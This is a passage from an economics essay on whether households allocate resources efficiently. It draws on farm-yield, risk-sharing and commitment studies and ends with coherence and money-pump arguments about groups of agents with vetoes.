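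Udry estimated that households could have grown about 6% more of the crops that both men and women planted by spreading the same labor and manure differently across their plots. This loss is much smaller than the gap in yields between men's and women's plots, partly because women's plots took up so little of the land. He estimated that spreading labor and manure better among the households in a village would have raised output by 13%, so less output was lost within households than between them.

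### Bad management or bad land

Udry found no sign in the recorded soil types and slopes that women had worse land. The gap was no smaller on plots within 100 metres of the house, so the walk to distant fields can't explain it. He also found no significant evidence that men and women used different farming methods. But he couldn't rule out that women's land was worse in ways the survey missed. For example, he suggested that a suitor might offer his future wife land that looks better than it is.

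Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, found a similar gap in a 2014 survey of Burkina Faso. Women's plots yielded about 25% less than men's after adjustments for crop, size and land quality. They then compared plots that belonged to a single farmer, where no conflict between spouses could arise. The plot that a farmer listed last yielded 9% less than his or her other plots. By the logic of Udry's test, these farmers were wasting their own resources. Rangel and Thomas think it more likely that farmers put more into the plots they know are good, and that the survey doesn't record these differences in quality.

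This shows that unmeasured land quality matters, but not that it accounts for the gap between men and women. Farmers may mention their best plots first. Land quality could explain that gap only if women's land were worse in ways nobody measured, and by enough to produce a difference almost three times as large.

Gollin and Udry (2021), in *Heterogeneity, Measurement Error, and Misallocation*, also use differences among one farmer's plots to estimate how unreliable such data are. In Tanzania and Uganda, they attribute up to 70% of the variance in measured productivity to late-season shocks, recording errors, and differences in land and other inputs. Aragón, Restuccia and Rud (2021), in *Heterogeneity, Measurement Error, and Misallocation in African Agriculture*, reply that this overstates the errors. If Gollin and Udry are even partly right, the 6% estimate for Burkina Faso is probably too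 high, because it counts any uneven treatment of similar-looking plots as waste, but random errors can't explain why the women's plots did worse on average.

Rangel and Thomas also tested whether the same households' purchases were consistent with efficiency, and did not reject it. But for households with several wives or an adult son, they had to allow for three decision makers. They sorted spending into seven categories, the minimum for such a test, and got the same result with eight and nine. Couples who don't cooperate can also look like a household with an extra decision maker, so the result is weak evidence that those households were efficient.

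The two kinds of test conflict less for the simplest households. Couples with no other adults at home passed the spending test for two decision makers, and the yield gap between their plots was only 14%, which could be due to chance. Some farming households probably waste part of their harvest, but nobody knows precisely how much.

### Why the manure stays on his plots

If a husband moved some manure to his wife's plot, she could repay him out of her larger harvest and still have more left than before. Udry argues that such bargains don't happen because the spouses can't rely on them. Husbands sometimes compensate their wives for work, but the couple may disagree about how much she did. Udry found no reports of wives paying husbands for their help, which is supposedly voluntary and which nobody monitors.

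Spouses don't trade manure because they can't enforce a promise, but land is hard to trade because control of it is insecure. In these villages, a household that lends out a plot for several years gradually loses its claim to it. Udry suspects that a wife who let her husband farm her land would also risk losing it, although he found no studies of lending between spouses.

Custom may also contribute. *The Role of Polygyny in the Intrahousehold Efficiency of Agricultural Production* (Dauphin, 2013) reports that members of many West African farming households must finish their tasks on the family's fields before working on their own. They then plant their own crops late, even when planting earlier would have raised the household's total output.

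### Bad luck and hidden money

Spouses can also waste opportunities to insure each other. Suppose a couple maximizes μu_A + (1 − μ)u_B with the same μ in good times and bad, where each utility depends only on that person's own spending. They will then divide their money so that

μu_A′ = (1 − μ)u_B′

With logarithmic utility, the wife always gets a fraction μ of whatever the couple has. Her spending falls when the couple becomes poorer, no matter whose crop failed.

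Stefan Dercon and Pramila Krishnan's *In Sickness and in Health* (2000) tested for this kind of insurance in rural Ethiopia by measuring how illness affected adults' nutrition. They found that poor households in the south did not fully share risk, and that women in those households bore most of the effects of bad luck. The study doesn't establish why, but secrecy is an unlikely reason because illness is hard to hide from the people one lives with.

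In *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation in Côte d'Ivoire* (2004), Esther Duflo and Udry studied families in which husbands and wives grow different crops that do well in different weather. The families spent more of their budget on food when the rain had favoured women's crops. Extra income from yams, which men grow but which custom reserves for the family's needs, went on food and schooling, not drink or tobacco. Everyone can see the rain, so again hidden information can't be the whole explanation. Families seem to follow norms that assign each kind of income to its own uses, and these norms stop husbands and wives from sharing the risk of bad weather.

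Jonathan Robinson gave random payments to members of 142 married couples in Kenya and reported the results in *Limited Insurance within the Household* (2012). Men spent more on themselves when they received a payment, but not when their wives did. The payments were too small to change anyone's lifetime income much, so an efficient couple with fixed weights should have spent his payment and hers the same way. The most likely explanation is again that spouses could not make enforceable promises to share, since a man who has just received a payment has little to gain that week from sharing it.

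Couples who don't share risk may still waste nothing in any single week, because once a husband has received a windfall, giving his wife half would leave him worse off. But both might have gained by agreeing beforehand to share whatever money came in.

Nava Ashraf's *Spousal Control and Intra-household Decision Making* (2009), an experiment with married couples in the Philippines, shows the role of private information more clearly. Men who could decide in private put money into their own accounts. Men whose wives would find out committed it to purchases for themselves, and men who had to discuss the decision with their wives beforehand put it into their wives' accounts. The response was strongest among men whose wives controlled the household's savings, and women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved in the same way. This suggests that people hide money because their spouses would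 otherwise decide how to use it.

Hidden income may also explain why households pass efficiency tests based on spending. Agüero (2003), in *Are Intra-household Allocations Efficient?*, could not reject efficiency among 1,224 childless couples in Brazilian cities. But he showed that a household can pass even when its members conceal income from one another, and in his simulations inefficient households often passed. He argues that people have less reason to hide what they produce than what they earn and spend, which might be why farm studies find waste more often.

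Some experiments have observed this waste directly. In *Do Spouses Realise Cooperative Gains?* (2011), Vegard Iversen, Cecile Jackson, Bereket Kebede and colleagues gave money to husbands and wives in rural Uganda, who could keep it or pay it into a common pool, where it grew. A couple earned most if both spouses paid in everything. Spouses often held some back because neither could be sure of getting a fair share of the pool, so couples left with less money than they could have had.

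Abigail Barr and colleagues ran similar games for *Cooperation in Polygynous Households* (2019) and found that husbands and wives in polygynous marriages cooperated less than monogamous couples. The least cooperative pairs were wives of the same husband. Evidence from farms is less consistent. Dauphin found that having several wives seemed to make farming more efficient in Burkina Faso and less efficient in Senegal, and made no apparent difference in Benin.

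### Could these households have done better?

Apps and Rees (2008), in *Testing the Pareto Efficiency of Household Resource Allocations*, accept that the Burkinabé farms were inefficient but deny that this refutes models in which a household maximizes a function of its members' utilities. Such a household will still produce too little if the better options aren't actually available to it.

In their model, a wife's land gives her power. If she hands some of it to a husband who can grow more on it, the couple's income rises immediately, but her smaller holding weakens her position later. To see how this could stop her, take the version of their model in which the spouses bargain. Suppose they start with half the land each, the harvest from a plot rises with the square root of its area, and on equal plots he produces twice as much as she does. Output is highest if she keeps only 20% of the land.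 If the couple starts with an income of £1,000 a year, the transfer has these effects:

| | Couple's income | Spending on shared goods | Her own spending | His own spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | £1,000 | £500 | £167 | £333 |
| After it, while she keeps her old power | £1,054 | £527 | £184 | £343 |
| After it, once her power has fallen | £1,054 | £527 | £105 | £422 |

She gains a little at first and then loses a good deal. Both would be better off if he could commit to keep giving her £184, but nothing forces him to. Without that commitment, it makes sense for her to refuse, and the couple forgoes £54 a year.

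This is a plausible account of why a wife keeps her land, but it doesn't explain why almost all the manure in Udry's data went on the men's plots. Apps and Rees's household uses fertilizer efficiently, given who holds the land, because putting some on the wife's plot doesn't give any land away. One could also assume that a bigger harvest would strengthen the wife's position and that her husband wants to prevent this. But each added constraint needs its own evidence, because if we add one whenever a household wastes something, no observation will ever count against the model.

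Apps and Rees say their model can be refuted, and they list landholdings that would refute the bargaining version. In the example, that version fails if the wife starts with less than 20% of the land, which is also her efficient share. If she had less, extra land would produce more if she farmed it than if her husband did, but Udry found the opposite. So these figures can't be used to reject the model where the women's land is less productive. The deciding factor is then how long she would have to live with less power, and Apps and Rees don't say how to measure that.

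If women hold on to land because they fear losing it, the gap should be smaller on plots that they inherited or have formal title to. Rangel and Thomas found a gap of 27% on such plots, compared with 25% on all plots. This is some evidence against the explanation, although a title may not protect a wife's land from her own husband.

The second-best reply supports a modest claim, that some couples do as well as they can when they can't rely on each other's promises. But such couples can still waste resources, since both partners in the example would be richer if they could make a binding agreement.

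Spouses are more likely to be efficient when each can see what the other has and does, and when whoever gives something up is repaid at once or benefits from what the couple shares. A man whose children eat from his wife's harvest has a reason to help her grow it, which may be why families lose less than villages do. Waste is more likely when people can hide money, when repayment depends on a promise, or when giving up an asset also means giving up power. Poverty doesn't seem to be decisive. Dercon and Krishnan found that insurance failed among poor households, but Udry found no significant gap between men's and women's yields in the Sahel, the poorest part of Burkina Faso.

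## Whether couples hold to fixed weights over time

A couple who can't rely on each other's promises might waste nothing in any single month and still do badly over a year. Economists therefore distinguish period-by-period efficiency from ex ante efficiency. The first requires each of a household's choices, taken alone, to be Pareto efficient. The second requires its whole plan, across all future dates and uncertain events, to be Pareto efficient when judged before any of them unfold. Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that tests of income pooling, proportionality and SR1 don't measure how a household divides its resources over time, so a couple could pass all of them and still fall short of ex ante efficiency.

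The couple who shared heating and a car show how large the loss can be. Their Pareto weight μ was 0.9 in January, when heating was expensive, and 0.1 in February, when trips were. With the purchases in the first row of the table below, the wife's utility over the two months is

(0.8 ln 37 + 0.2 ln 26) + (0.8 ln 26 + 0.2 ln 37) = ln 37 + ln 26 = ln 962

The husband's total is the same. The table compares this with what they would have got from a fixed weight of 0.5, and from a weight that moved in the opposite direction.

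| Weight in January, then February | Heating and trips in January | Heating and trips in February | Total utility of each spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.1 | 37 and 26 | 26 and 37 | ln 962 = 6.87 |
| 0.1, then 0.9 | 13 and 74 | 74 and 13 | ln 962 = 6.87 |
| 0.5 in both | 25 and 50 | 50 and 25 | ln 1,250 = 7.13 |

The swing is as bad for each spouse as keeping the fixed weight of 0.5 but having about 12% less of everything in both months. Any fixed weight between about 0.35 and 0.65 would leave both of them better off than the swing.

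The loss arises because the spouses pass up a trade between the two months. At a weight of 0.9, a small sacrifice by the wife would give her husband about nine times as much utility as she gave up. In February, a small sacrifice by him would do the same for her. If each gave up a little in the month when the weight favoured them, both would be better off. If the spouses' tastes don't change and they are equally patient, such a trade exists whenever the weight differs between two dates, so ex ante efficiency requires the weight to stay the same.

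The same calculations apply to a single month when the couple doesn't yet know the prices. If the two sets of prices are equally likely, both spouses would agree beforehand to fix the weight at 0.5. Once they know that heating is the expensive good, the wife would prefer a weight of 0.9, so the agreement lasts only if she keeps to it anyway.

When the weight swings the other way, the couple's purchases show no sign of the loss. In each month the other month's bundle would have cost £161, more than their £100, so they never turned down something they later chose. One person happy to replace heating with trips whenever heating became expensive could have bought the same things. A household can therefore pass a test for a single utility function while both members are 12% worse off than they need to be.

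This makes it harder to find a household that wastes nothing and has no single utility function. If the spouses are equally patient and their tastes are stable, an ex ante efficient couple has a fixed weight and so behaves like one person. The shifts in power that lead a couple to violate the unitary model then also make it inefficient over time. The fixed weight may still differ between couples, as with the two couples with savings in different names, so a survey could reject income pooling even if every couple in it were ex ante efficient.

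### Full, limited and no commitment

Whether couples keep a fixed weight depends on how firmly they can commit to a plan. Under full commitment, the spouses agree on a plan when they marry and carry it out whatever happens, so the weight never changes. Under limited commitment, they follow the plan until one of them would do better by leaving. The weight then shifts just far enough to make that spouse willing to stay. With no commitment, they bargain again each period, and the weight depends only on their current circumstances.

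To see how the weight moves in each case, suppose each spouse cares only about his or her own spending and has logarithmic utility, so the wife's weight equals her share of the couple's money. The husband would leave if his share fell below 30%. The lowest share the wife would accept depends on how well off she would be without him. Assume that, with no commitment, each spouse gets his or her minimum share every year and the two split the rest equally.

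| Year | What happens | Lowest share she would accept | Her share with full commitment | With limited commitment | With no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They marry | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | She gets a small pay rise | 40% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | She gets a much better job | 60% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | She loses that job | 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

With limited commitment the small pay rise changes nothing, because she still prefers her marriage to leaving. The better job does change her share, and the change lasts after the job has gone. In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) write the rule for spouse j in year t as

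μⱼₜ = μⱼₜ₋₁ + νⱼₜ

Here νⱼₜ is zero unless spouse j would otherwise leave. In the example, both spouses start with a weight of 0.5. In year 3 the wife's weight rises by 0.25 to 0.75, which is 60% of the new total of 1.25. If no division could have given both spouses their minimum, they would have separated.

The example is simplified by giving each spouse a minimum for one year at a time. In the full model, each spouse compares everything they expect from the rest of the marriage with everything they expect outside it. As in the bargaining models, "outside" can mean divorce or an uncooperative marriage.

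Full commitment is ex ante efficient, but no commitment generally isn't, because the spouses can't insure each other against events that change their bargaining positions. Limited commitment falls in between. The spouses do as well as they can given that either may leave, which economists call second-best efficiency, but both could expect to do better if neither could leave. Moving the weight further than needed to keep a spouse from leaving would make things worse, since it would take the couple further from their original plan.

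Even limited commitment requires considerable restraint. In year 2, the wife could have pressed for 55% but didn't. Theloudis and colleagues note that if two self-interested spouses know when their marriage will end, standard game theory predicts the outcome with no commitment. Neither has any reason to honour an old agreement in the final period, so neither has a reason to honour it in the period before, and so on back to the start of the marriage. Limited commitment therefore has to rest on something else, such as affection, habit or an uncertain end date.

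These differences matter for policies that try to give women more say by paying them. Under full commitment, a payment introduced after the wedding can't alter the division of resources. With no commitment, it does, but only while the payment continues. Under limited commitment, a large enough improvement in how well off a wife would be on her own may raise her share permanently, while a small one has no effect. Chiappori and Mazzocco expect that even a one-off transfer worth half a year's income would rarely shift power, except in couples who were already close to separating. This might partly explain why the Kenyan cash transfer trial found few differences between paying husbands and paying wives.

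Couples can also change what each would have if they separated. Suppose a family would have more to share if the wife stayed at home, but giving up work would leave her badly off after a divorce. Chiappori and Mazzocco explain that a cooperative couple under limited commitment should ask her to stay at home and protect her another way, perhaps by putting the house in her name. A wife who can't count on such protection will keep her job even though this leaves the family with less to share, as the wife in the earlier farming example kept her land. Some legal systems make protection difficult because courts may ignore prenuptial agreements or the name on the deeds.

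### Tests in the United States and Japan

Nobody can observe a Pareto weight, so researchers look for its effects on what couples spend and how much they work. The earliest of these tests, in Mazzocco's *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (2007), uses how households spread their spending over time. A household that plans ahead tries to make an extra pound worth as much to it next year as this year, after allowing for interest and impatience, a condition called an Euler equation. If the household has one utility function, nothing it already knew this year should help predict departures from this condition.

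Chiappori and Mazzocco illustrate the test with two couples who are alike except that one wife has a college degree and the other stopped after high school. Both wives dislike risk more than their husbands do. If the graduate has more say, her household will be more cautious and its spending steadier from year to year. The wives' education will then help predict how the two couples' spending changes, which contradicts a model in which both couples share one utility function. It doesn't contradict full commitment, because the wives' education differed before they married. But suppose an unexpected increase in student grants lets the second wife get a degree five years later. Full commitment implies that this won't change the couple's weight. If her household's spending then becomes steadier, the weight has probably moved.

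Tests on American data rejected full commitment on this basis. Another explanation is possible, since studying for a degree might make someone more cautious without giving her more power. Chiappori and Mazzocco also discuss an earlier study by Orazio Attanasio and Guglielmo Weber, who could not reject the usual Euler equation once they allowed for family size, the wife's wage, whether she had a job and similar variables. These variables might matter because they change what a household needs, or because they measure the wife's power. The American result is easier to trust if the variables that move the weight couldn't easily change tastes.

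A test that uses only total spending can also miss a change in the weight entirely. If both spouses have logarithmic utility, as in the four-year example, such a change alters how much each spouse gets but not how the couple divides its total spending between this year and next. This can't explain the American rejection, but it makes a failure to reject full commitment elsewhere weak evidence for full commitment.

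A Japanese survey avoids this problem because it recorded each spouse's own spending and use of time. Lise and Yamada (2014), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, compared how the wife's weight responded to the spouses' relative wages when they married and to later changes in relative wages that they could not have predicted. Relative wages at marriage had a strong effect. Unpredicted changes had about half that effect, which was statistically significant only when the changes were large.

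Limited commitment predicts this pattern, in which couples share small shocks and renegotiate after large ones. But with no commitment, a small change in wages would also change the weight only slightly, and small effects are harder to detect. The lack of a significant response to small shocks therefore supports limited commitment only if the data were precise enough to detect the response that repeated bargaining would produce.

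### Whether last year's news still matters

Theloudis and colleagues distinguish limited commitment from no commitment by looking at whether past events affect a couple's behaviour after they have stopped affecting the couple's circumstances. Such events should matter only if the couple is still keeping to an agreement that the events changed. In the four-year example, the wife's current circumstances are the same in years 1 and 4. Her share is also the same with no commitment, but with limited commitment it is higher in year 4 because of the job she once had.

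For small changes, they approximate the movement of a spouse's weight by

Δ ln μₜ = a·Δ ln zₜ + b·Δ ln μₜ₋₁

where Δ means the change since the year before and z is something that strengthens that spouse's position. Under full commitment, a and b are both zero. With no commitment, a is positive and b is zero. Under limited commitment both are positive, with b no greater than 1, so the influence of past events fades as later ones accumulate.

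They applied this to hours of work, using about two decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. They used changes in wages as the news. A wage change also affects hours by changing what an hour of work earns and how rich the couple is, so they had to separate these effects from any shift in power. A wife who gains power should work less while her husband works more. If the couple had simply become richer, both would tend to work less. If she were only responding to better hourly pay, she would tend to work more.

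After allowing for these other influences, they found the distinctive pattern, in which good news about a person's wage reduced that person's hours and increased the partner's. This held for both current news and news from several earlier years. They rejected the full-commitment model because current news mattered, and the no-commitment model because earlier news also mattered.

The test still depends on some assumptions. A weight that moves in jumps follows the smooth formula closely only if the jumps are small. Last year's wage must affect this year's hours only through the couple's savings and the weight, but it may also affect them in other ways, for example by changing what people expect to earn. The sample consists of married couples, and those who stay together may be better at keeping agreements than those who part. The test also does not apply directly to couples who hide things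 from each other. Bellue, Doepke and Tertilt (2024), in *Private Information in the Family*, argue that both private information and limited commitment affect how couples share their income.

The average also hides large differences between couples. Many showed no sign that news about wages shifted the weight between spouses, while others renegotiated in the way limited commitment predicts. The couples in the first group may have made a firm commitment, or they may never have had a shock big enough to make either spouse think of leaving. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because limited and full commitment lead to the same choices as long as neither spouse is tempted to leave. In either case the weight stayed fixed, and the couple could have acted like a single agent over those years.

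### Apparent conflicts between the results

Some of the disagreement comes from terminology. Mazzocco contrasts full efficiency with "no commitment". Chiappori and Mazzocco describe the alternative in the same test as limited commitment, because the plan stands although either spouse can leave. Rejecting full efficiency in that test therefore need not conflict with the later rejection of no commitment. Likewise, Lise and Yamada interpret their results as limited commitment, while Theloudis and colleagues classify Lise and Yamada's model as one with no commitment. All three studies find that unexpected events during a marriage matter, which is evidence against full commitment. Only the test with old news was designed to distinguish limited commitment from no commitment.

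Divorce law reforms, discussed earlier as distribution factors, can also be used to test full commitment. If couples had fully committed at the wedding, a later reform shouldn't affect how those who stay married divide their resources. Alessandra Voena's 2015 study of unilateral divorce uses a model of limited commitment in which each spouse's alternative to the marriage is divorce. Theloudis and colleagues point out that when a study assumes a form of commitment in advance, its conclusions depend on that assumption. Voena's model can help explain how such a law affects couples, but it doesn't test limited commitment against repeated bargaining.

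Evidence from poor rural areas is harder to interpret. Chiappori and Mazzocco suggest that full commitment may be a reasonable approximation in traditional societies where divorce is costly, because the threat to leave is less credible. Botosaru, Muris and Pendakur (2021), in *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects*, assume full commitment to estimate how Bangladeshi households share their resources, but they don't present this as a test of the assumption. But the Kenyan husbands spent their small windfalls on themselves, which is evidence against full commitment and probably against limited commitment too, since such a small payment would hardly make anyone want to leave.

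The Kenyan result looks more like no commitment, perhaps because a man who can't easily divorce can still refuse to share. It also concerns small sums over a few weeks, whereas the American and Japanese studies follow wages over years. Couples may keep a broad agreement about who works and who gets what, but still fail to share a windfall.

### Spouses who differ in patience

A fixed weight makes a couple behave like an ordinary single agent only if the spouses discount the future at the same rate. Suppose, to take a deliberately extreme case, that each year of delay cuts the value of a benefit by 10% for the wife and by half for the husband. The couple gives both spouses equal weight and has to choose between a modest holiday in one year, worth 10 units of utility to each of them when they take it, and a better one in two years, worth 14.

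| | Modest holiday | Better holiday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife, deciding now | 9.0 | 11.3 | Better |
| Husband, deciding now | 5.0 | 3.5 | Modest |
| Average, deciding now | 7.0 | 7.4 | Better |
| Wife, deciding a year later | 10.0 | 12.6 | Better |
| Husband, deciding a year later | 10.0 | 7.0 | Modest |
| Average, deciding a year later | 10.0 | 9.8 | Modest |

The couple changes its mind even though neither spouse does. If it has paid a deposit on the better holiday, it loses the deposit when it cancels. Averaging the spouses' valuations makes the couple discount the first year of delay more heavily than later years. It values utility after one year at 70% of utility today and utility after two years at 53%, so the first year of delay reduces the value by 30% and the second by about 24%. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in individuals, which economists call hyperbolic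 discounting.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a general result of this kind in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015). When people who differ in patience must choose one stream of consumption to share, any way of combining their utilities that respects Pareto efficiency and has no dictator is time-inconsistent, which means that a group applying the same method again later will sometimes overturn its own plan.

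The couple can avoid this by fixing the weights at the start and never averaging afresh. The husband's yearly halving then also reduces the weight on his utility in later years. After one year, her utility counts for 0.45 and his for 0.25, or 64% and 36% of the total. With those proportions the better holiday scores 10.6 against 10, so the couple keeps to its plan. The plan is ex ante efficient and maximizes a single function over the whole marriage. But that function can rank the same options differently in different years, and someone who didn't know when the couple had married couldn't work out how patient they would be.

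If the spouses spend money separately instead of sharing a holiday, the same plan favours the husband early and the wife later. With logarithmic utility and an equal start, her share of their spending rises from 50% to 64%, 76% and then 85% over three years. An economist might conclude that she was gaining power every year, although the couple was only carrying out its original agreement. By the third year, the husband has a motive to reopen that agreement. Because this drift would happen whatever news the couple received, tests of commitment look for responses to unexpected events. Theloudis and colleagues assume that the spouses are equally patient, so their model has no such drift.

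Spouses can also look impatient as a couple when neither is. Suppose two people share £120 for two months, each cares equally about both months, and each can draw on the joint account without asking. In the second month, they split whatever is left equally. With logarithmic utility, each will take £40 in the first month and have only £20 in the second. Both would prefer £30 each month, but each gets back only 50p of every pound they leave in the account. The equal split is efficient given the couple's total spending each month, so the only inefficiency is that they save too little.

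In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) tested whether each Spanish household's purchases over time could come from one stable utility function and a constant discount rate. An older version of the test, which assumes that households report everything exactly, had rejected this model even for people who live alone. Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for reporting errors, requiring only that people report their total spending accurately on average. They found no significant evidence against the model for single people but still rejected it for couples. They suggest that the couples' inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences.

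The rejection doesn't show how the couples combined their preferences. The model assumes that members of a household are equally patient and know their future income. Couples could fail the test because one spouse is more patient than the other, because the weight on each spouse's preferences changed, or because they had more income surprises than single people did.

In *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) tried to distinguish individual inconsistency from both differences between spouses and renegotiation, with a data set that Aguiar and Kashaev also used. They found that most households' choices fitted a model in which each person's own preferences were stable, and that letting the spouses' patience differ by a limited amount was enough to account for 98.4% of the sample.

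So a couple in the Spanish data may look inconsistent even if its weight was fixed from the start. This doesn't contradict the American and Japanese evidence that weights move, because a short panel contains few large shocks, and a model that lets spouses differ in one more way is easier to satisfy. As with the Russian couples, the Spanish figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many shoppers choosing at random would have passed. To distinguish a difference in patience from a renegotiation, a researcher would have to see whether a couple's spending changes direction after a lost job or an inheritance, or drifts in the same direction regardless.

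## Whether coherence arguments apply to an efficient group

According to the coherence argument, a system that doesn't act as if it maximized one utility function will accept avoidable losses. For a couple, this could mean that a trader can profit from inconsistencies in what the couple buys or that both spouses end up worse off than they had to be, and either can happen without the other.

### What a trader could extract from a couple

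Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, put a price on inconsistent purchases. Suppose a household buys bundle x at prices p and bundle x′ at prices p′, and each time the other bundle would have cost less. A trader who buys each bundle when it is cheaper, and sells it to the household when the household wants it, makes a profit of

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)

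where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the household spends on the two bundles.

Each month, the couple with the heating and the car spent £100 on a bundle that would have cost £89 at the other month's prices. If prices kept alternating, a trader could buy the two bundles for £178 and sell them to the couple for £200. The index is 11%, because the trader's £22 profit is 11% of the £200 the couple spent.

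The couple loses the £22 even if no such trader exists. They could have kept it by buying February's bundle in January and January's in February. If both spouses care equally about the two months, neither would have minded the swap.

But the index can be positive when nobody loses anything. Suppose the wife is away for most of February and the husband for most of January, so she cares nine times as much about January as about February, and he cares nine times as much about February as about January. If they have an equal say in the plan as a whole, her weight should be 0.9 in January and 0.1 in February. These weights led to the original purchases, so in this case the couple wastes nothing, but the index is still 11%.

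The index can also be zero when both spouses lose. This happens if they care equally about the two months and her weight moves from 0.1 to 0.9, because in each month they cannot afford the other month's bundle.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They had 26 observations of each household's spending on fourteen kinds of food. No single utility function could explain the purchases of 396 households, but the index was typically only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month.

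The test did not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent and that errors in the recorded prices had caused the violations. This is weak evidence of consistency, because the test rejects less often than it should. Smaller households had more severe violations, which is surprising if the violations came mainly from disagreements between members. But older and poorer households also had more severe violations, so household size may not be the cause.

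The average index is also impractical to compute for large data sets, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in a comment on the paper. With 26 observations, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles of purchases to check for each household.

Even a large index wouldn't show that a household had fallen for a money pump in the philosophers' sense. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson requires that the victims know in advance what choices they will face and still pay for something they could have kept for free. In January, a couple may not know February's prices or who will have more say by then.

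### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that some groups avoid sure losses without having a utility function. He imagined a two-member committee that swaps one pizza for another only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is there too. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one member would object.

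The committee has incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If it were indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, a small improvement to either one would make the committee prefer it. But suppose both members like olives. The mushroom lover may still refuse to give up mushroom for pepperoni with olives. A utility function would then have to give mushroom the same score as both pepperoni and pepperoni with olives, even though both members think the olives are an improvement.

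The committee is safe from money pumps because every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. No series of such swaps can bring it back to the pizza it started with and a penny less. Wentworth adds that such a committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they never go in a circle. So if a system has gaps in its preferences but no circles, we can describe it as several utility maximizers who each hold a veto.

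He also applied the idea to financial markets. Trading moves wealth between traders, which changes how the market as a whole responds to the same prices. The distribution of wealth plays much the same role as the Pareto weight in a household, since an outsider who sees only prices and total purchases can't see it.

Unlike the veto committee, a household has to choose. The committee can always keep the pizza it has, but a couple with £100 to spend on heating and trips has no earlier bundle to fall back on. At any given weight, the couple ranks every pair of bundles, so its preferences are complete, but they change when power shifts.

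This can expose a couple to a money pump that the committee would avoid. Suppose the couple holds February's bundle of 26 units of heating and 37 trips, and the wife's weight is 0.9. A trader offers them January's bundle of 37 units of heating and 26 trips, minus a fee of 10% of each good. They accept because the weighted sum of their utilities rises, although the husband is worse off. Her weight then falls to 0.1, and the trader offers to reverse the swap for another 10%. They accept again and end up with about 21 units of heating and 30 trips, 19% less of each than they started with.

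If the husband had held a veto, he would have blocked the first swap. The couple could also have refused if they had known her weight was about to fall. In practice, a trader would probably get few such opportunities, since the American evidence suggests that many couples' weights rarely change.

### A contract that fills the gaps

A veto protects members from losses but can also prevent gains. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this objection to Wentworth in conversation and published a version of the exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023).

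In one of its examples, somebody offers Alice and Bob two trades. The first would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would have one more pepper. Soares expects competent people to find a way to do this, because they want the peppers.

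Wentworth was persuaded, and he and David Lorell worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and score the toppings like this:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace whatever pizza they have, and either can veto a swap. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before the offers arrive, John could promise not to veto the first swap, and David could promise not to veto the second.

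Whether both gain depends on which offers are likely. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. The table shows on how many evenings out of 27, on average, they would end up with each topping.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Both make the promise | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| John always promises, David does so on two evenings in three | 1 | 17 | 9 |

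If both always make the promise, John's total score over the 27 evenings rises from 59 to 66, but David's rises only from 59 to 60. If David scored anchovy slightly higher, at 4, the deal would leave him worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by making the promises random. In the last row of the table, anchovy is as common as it was without a contract, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom on three evenings, so both men gain however either of them scores anchovy.

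The general argument has three premises:

1. Suppose every member prefers one option to another, but the group can't rank a third option against either. Then some contract would make the better option more likely and the worse one less likely, without changing how often the third occurs.
2. The members will sign such a contract whenever they can.
3. A group with no gaps of this kind left acts as if it maximized one utility function.

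The first premise holds because one promise makes the third option more common and the other makes it less common, so the members can adjust the probabilities of the two promises until these effects cancel out. This requires each of the relevant offers to have a positive chance of arriving.

For the third premise, we can sort the options into classes so that the group never swaps one option for another in the same class. If no gaps of this kind are left, every option in one class beats every option in the next class down. Numbering the classes from worst to best then gives a utility function, which assigns the same number to all options in a class even though the group may refuse to swap them.

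Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for John and David, in their example, to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they decide whether to accept a pizza. They suggest that the example could still describe a system whose preferences come from a designer, from evolution or from a training process. They also assume that the members agree about which offers are likely.

### Avoiding losses without a contract

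Elliott Thornley replied that members who think ahead can make the same gains while keeping their preferences incomplete. He had already discussed a money pump for incomplete preferences in *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. They might swap the egg for the album, and then trade the album back for the egg and pay a dollar. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

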